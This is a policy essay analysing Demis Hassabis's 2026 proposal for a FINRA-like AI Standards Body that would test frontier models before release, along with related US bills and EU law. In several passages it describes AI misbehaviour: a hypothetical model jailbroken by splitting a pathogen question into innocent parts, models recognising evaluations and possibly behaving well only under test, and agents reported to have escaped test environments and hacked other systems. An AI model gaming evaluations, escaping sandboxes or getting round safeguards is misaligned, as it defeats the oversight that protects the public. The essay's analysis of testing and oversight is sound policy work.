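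Rivals might have gone ahead anyway, as OpenAI did. Governments could have tried to stop them, much as they restrict nuclear material. That would have been easier when few people knew how to build such systems, and it would be very hard now that several companies and at least two countries are competing. Minton Beddoes told the Davos audience that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years" from the real world. The idea helps explain what Hassabis thinks went wrong, but it is less useful as a plan for 2026.

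### Hassabis as a competitor

Critics can fairly say that Hassabis ran one of the racing labs. When ChatGPT became popular, he told Mallaby "this is war". At Davos, he wished for a slower pace but said in the same conversation that Google was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly". Minton Beddoes ended by telling him and Amodei that they could do something about the pace.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that his company was an important actor but "only one actor in this space". He was talking about sharing the benefits of AI, but the same answer applies to the race between labs. The answer is a reasonable defence in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that is careful alone gains nothing because its rival releases the model anyway. A lab can race without contradicting its own call for a rule that would slow everyone down.

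He also had limited control over what Google did. When he sold DeepMind, he obtained a pledge that the military would never use its AI, but ten years later it no longer held, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

But every lab can say it is only one actor, and Google has less of an excuse than most. A delay would hurt Google less than OpenAI, because Google has a hugely profitable business while OpenAI depends on investors. Google could publicly promise to delay whenever its rivals verifiably did the same. It wouldn't have to slow down unless they did, so being only one actor is no reason not to make the promise.

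## The regulation he proposes

Hassabis wants an outside body to hold every frontier lab to the same rules, so that safety would depend less on what any one company promises. He told Levin at Stanford that ordinary regulation is too slow. Something new happens in AI every week, he said, and a rule from two years earlier would seem "like ancient history" and almost certainly be wrong. He wanted light, "fleet-footed" "smart regulation" that could follow the actual risks rather than the ones people had worried about years before.

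In the conversation McDowell introduced, Hassabis said the leading labs should probably inform the rules because they see new problems first. He also said leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of the checks AI needs. That is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of the law, but someone still has to choose the tests, and if the experts disagree, it matters a great deal who chooses them.

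On 14 July 2026, less than eight weeks after the talk, Hassabis published the plan he had promised Levin. In it, he proposes a US-led Standards Body to test frontier models before release.

### How FINRA works

The model for the Standards Body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*.

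FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms and watches trading for signs of fraud. If a broker talks a retired customer into dozens of pointless trades to earn commission, FINRA can fine the firm and bar the broker from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

This arrangement partly suits Hassabis's purpose. An industry-funded body can usually pay specialists more than a government department can, and it can change its rules without waiting for Congress. But the SEC has to approve most new FINRA rules, and it can take up to 240 days over a disputed one. A Standards Body that needed such approval for every new test could not keep up with AI, so its government overseer would have to approve the procedure for making tests and let the staff write the tests.

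FINRA's power also comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades for the American public to join, so a broker cannot quit FINRA and stay in the same business. Until Congress or a regulator made testing compulsory, the Standards Body would be funded like FINRA but would not have its power.

### From a voluntary test to a condition of sale

Hassabis wants the Standards Body to choose benchmarks and a threshold on them, and to raise or replace these as AI improves. Any model above the threshold would be a Frontier Model, and its developer a Frontier Lab. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computers against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. He would exempt models below the threshold to protect start-ups and universities.

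At first, labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. It would also test whether agents try to bypass their safety restrictions or show signs of deception. Hassabis wants it to check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that people can read the model's reasoning.

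The staff would renew the tests perhaps every quarter, consulting the labs at first. Later they would write held-out tests, which the labs have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass. Once the process proved "effective and robust", every Frontier Model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

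An imaginary model called Heron scores 78 on the body's benchmarks, above the threshold of 70. Its developer plans to release it on 1 March and gives the body access on 30 January. One team tests whether Heron can break into protected machines in a copy of a company's network. A National Laboratory asks it for help with dangerous pathogens. Another team gives it an office task with an easy way to cheat, then reads its reasoning to see whether it cheats and hides the fact. Heron does well until a tester splits a forbidden question about a pathogen into twenty innocent-looking ones, and it answers them all.

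In the voluntary stage, the body would report this to the developer. The developer would probably fix the problem and ask for another test, but could still release Heron on 1 March. In the compulsory stage, the developer would have to wait until Heron passed. If a customer found another way round the safeguards in April, the developer would work with the body to close it. By then the staff might have retired the network test because every new model was beating it.

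Hassabis does not say what would count as passing. A model that scores high on a hacking test could help criminals, but it could also help a hospital find holes in its own defences. The body might fail Heron for being able to hack, or only for letting the wrong people use that ability. The first policy would eventually bar almost every capable model from the market, while the second depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people with more time than the testers had. He also does not say who would decide that the process was robust enough to become compulsory, or whether a lab could appeal.

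If the body raises the thresholds as models improve, a model that counts as frontier this year will be exempt in a year or two, even though it will be just as able to help someone make a pathogen. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed limit for the most dangerous abilities and raising only the threshold for general capability.

### Who pays and who writes the tests

The obvious worry is that the labs will control a regulator they pay for. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who between them have advised the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute on AI, compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so the agencies had a reason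 to rate generously.

The comparison is only partly fair, because there would be only one Standards Body, so a lab could not choose a more lenient one. Hassabis also told Axios that independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, should hold a majority on the board. FINRA has a similar rule. But the Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members of a board gradually acquire conflicts of interest. That risk would be acute in AI, because many leading independent experts have worked for a lab, advise one or may want to join one.

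A better safeguard is to keep industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe. The three writers propose that only neutral funders pay for the safety standards, while the labs pay for shared testing equipment. Hassabis would still get the computing power he wants from industry, but his plan to develop the early tests in consultation with the labs would have to change, at least for setting the pass mark.

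Smaller companies have a related complaint. In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them". Hassabis can answer that companies below the threshold would be exempt. But a growing company would have to pay for testing just as it became a serious competitor, and its larger rivals would have helped write the tests. Giving smaller developers seats on the board and charging fees in proportion to revenue would each partly meet this objection.

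### A joint slowdown under competition law

Coordinating a slowdown is the boldest part of the plan because it could get labs out of the prisoner's dilemma, but it is also legally risky. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a joint slowdown is close to that. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together would bring scrutiny from competition authorities, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on what kind of safety coordination regulators would allow.

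If labs agreed among themselves to slow down for safety, their defence in court would be much like one the US Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled, in effect, that a trade group cannot excuse a limit on competition by saying that competition is dangerous.

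A slowdown ordered by a federal body with authority from Congress would be much easier to defend than a private pact. Three years earlier, the same court had let the New York Stock Exchange keep its fixed commissions, which would normally have been illegal price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. An executive order might not be enough, however, since the exchange's protection came from a law. Sharing safety test results is less risky than agreeing on a pace, so the body could start with that while Congress settled the rest.

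Even a legal slowdown would need to be defined, and Hassabis does not say whether labs would delay releases, train smaller models or stop some kinds of research. Delayed releases would be easy to check but would do little about a race that continues inside the labs.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The framework could apply to all frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models could have the hacking abilities that were then causing alarm, as well as more serious biological and nuclear abilities. He called the existing cyber risks "warning shots" and added that the labs' own future models would be dangerous too.

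Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but cannot recall an open one once people have copied it. Open models would also need a stricter test that measures what they can do with their safeguards removed, since someone with a copy of the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests.

A Chinese company that has no American customers loses nothing by ignoring the US market, and Americans can download its model from a server abroad. The law could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model and American businesses from using it. That would keep it out of most offices, but a determined criminal could still get it. Such a company would have even less reason to take part during the voluntary stage, although Hassabis thinks being a Frontier Lab would carry prestige.

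He hopes the American framework would lead to shared international standards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo are unlikely to readily accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of what is safe. The article also points out that foreign spies would have a strong interest in a single organisation with early access to every frontier model. The body would have to share enough for other countries to trust its results while keeping the models secure, and Hassabis's plan does not yet show how.

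### What thirty days of testing can miss

Thirty days is plenty for some tests. Suppose Heron gives dangerous help once in every 10,000 attempts. If p is the chance of a bad answer on each attempt and n is the number of attempts, then

chance of seeing at least one bad answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it, which automated software can easily run. But a trial of whether Heron helps beginners do real laboratory work could take months, because people have to learn techniques and wait for experiments. Since Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, a lab in the voluntary stage could give the testers only a week.

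Renewing the tests every quarter may also be too slow. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would be able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the time each new set came out.

The calculation for Heron assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, a difference researchers exposed by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects this may not act on it, but if it behaved perfectly whenever it did suspect a test, testers would need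 25 times as many attempts to catch the same fault.

Hassabis's insistence on readable reasoning would help here, because testers could see when a model suspects it is being tested, provided it writes the suspicion down. The body could also make its tests more like ordinary work and keep monitoring models after release. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly objects to certifying a model at a single moment when developers keep changing it, and says there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A more basic problem is that testers now get access only when a company agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

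A check 30 days before release cannot prevent harm that happens during earlier testing or use inside the lab. Developers use new models for months before selling them, including for AI research, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026. Hassabis does recommend strong internal security, and a slowdown would cover development as well as sales, but his plan has no inspection that begins when a lab first uses a powerful model. This is the plan's most serious gap, given how much he worries about systems that improve themselves. The body could close it by requiring tests before a model gets access to the lab's own computers and research code.

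### Support, opposition and the steps so far

The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would largely repeat an existing government request, with a specialist organisation to do the testing. On 2 June 2026, six weeks before the essay, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order also created classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to Mullick (2026) in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*.

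Later in June, the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the Anthropic episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode also gives labs a selfish reason to cooperate, since a month of predictable testing may harm them less than a sudden ban.

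Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published plans in the same five weeks. Like Hassabis, both want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single US-led system that can restrict dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The three disagree about how much power Washington should hold, as The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out. Amodei prefers something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. Such an agency would depend less on the labs for money but would find it harder to match their salaries.

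Hassabis had briefed the administration before publishing and said the "noises" he was hearing were very positive. He wanted the body running before the end of the year. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry, a story Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the proposal, which would have the regulator report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the effort then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

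The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing. Amodei also called for slower AI development that day. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the sentiment, but Musk's support for a slower pace does not commit him to the Standards Body. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

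Opposition was strong in the same week. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and that Jensen Huang called the talk of catastrophe irresponsible.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 28 September the three labs were planning a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", again modelled on FINRA. This is the most concrete step so far, but in July the labs had asked for federal oversight, and now they were planning a body of their own. Without the government behind it, the authority could not compel Meta or a Chinese lab to take part, and a slowdown it arranged would be more like the engineers' pact than the stock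 exchange's commissions. It could still develop tests that a later regulator might adopt. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there was no sign that it had begun testing models, so Hassabis's deadline looked out of reach.

### European law and the bills in Congress

The European Union already has some of the powers Hassabis wants for the Standards Body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported this in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

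*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of the US Congress had made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none is law.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | When testing happens | What the decision-maker can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June order | Signed | The company, which can refuse the request | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing under the request itself |
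| Standards Body, voluntary stage | Proposal | The lab | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| Standards Body, compulsory stage | Proposal | The body, under federal oversight | Before release | Deployment in the US |
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | Developers test their models, and the Commission can run its own evaluations | Access to the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce Department regulator | In evaluations the regulator sets up | Dangerous models |
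| MONITOR Act | Bill | Commerce Department regulator | Before release, which needs approval | Release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Department regulator | While government evaluators work inside the companies | Dangerous models and overly fast growth in capabilities |

The EU decides which models need the closest attention partly by how much computation their training used. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the Commission can change that threshold. Hassabis would use benchmarks instead. They measure ability directly, whereas a more efficient method can produce a stronger model with less computation. But a lab could train its model to score just below a benchmark threshold, and computation is easier to measure and harder to disguise. A regulator could sensibly use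 both.

European law also has a gap in how it covers AI systems before release. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that hacked other systems, according to the Reuters account. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

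Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the American proposals, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, but a government office would give the approval. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put evaluators inside the labs to see models long before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is a stronger power than coordinating a slowdown.

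The SAFE AI Act shows why Hassabis worries about speed. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, a few months before the earliest date he now gives for AGI. A Standards Body could start sooner because its voluntary stage needs no law, but its compulsory stage would probably have to wait for Congress too. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so a model could pass a federal test and still fail to meet a state's requirements.

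### Whether wrong regulation is worse than none

In the October interview with The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis seemed to turn against regulation altogether. "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," he said, as Kanchwala quotes him. 程 gives a fuller version in Chinese, in which Hassabis first says that it is completely wrong to regulate something now, when we do not even fully understand it, and that doing so would almost certainly produce the wrong regulation. In the version from 澎湃新闻, he objects more narrowly to rushing to legislate before people understand the technology well enough.

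Much of this repeats what he told Levin in May, when he said that rules written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong. It also fits the sequence in his July plan, where the body tests its methods on volunteers before they become compulsory. He still wanted action, and at a summit in Dublin in the same month he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards, according to a report that Kanchwala cites. He also told the Journal that he was "very much in the solutions business" and that anyone without a solution should probably work harder, according to Hunt (2026) in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*.

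In the October remark, Hassabis repeated his case for adaptable rules but left out half of his July argument. His July essay said that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and gave this as a reason to act urgently, whereas in October he gave poor understanding as a reason to hold back. If governments had to wait until they fully understood AI, they could not make his own tests compulsory either, since he expects AGI within three years and says nobody knows what will happen.

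The general claim that wrong regulation is worse than none is also doubtful. It can be true, for example if hospitals trust an unsafe model because it has a worthless certificate, or if a clumsy ban delays a cure. But a needless 30-day test delays a lab by only a month, whereas without a necessary test, a model that helps make a pathogen could reach millions of people. A wrong rule also does less harm if it doesn't last long. Hassabis designed the Standards Body to replace its tests every few months, and if it could do that, it would have less reason than most regulators to worry about starting with the wrong ones.
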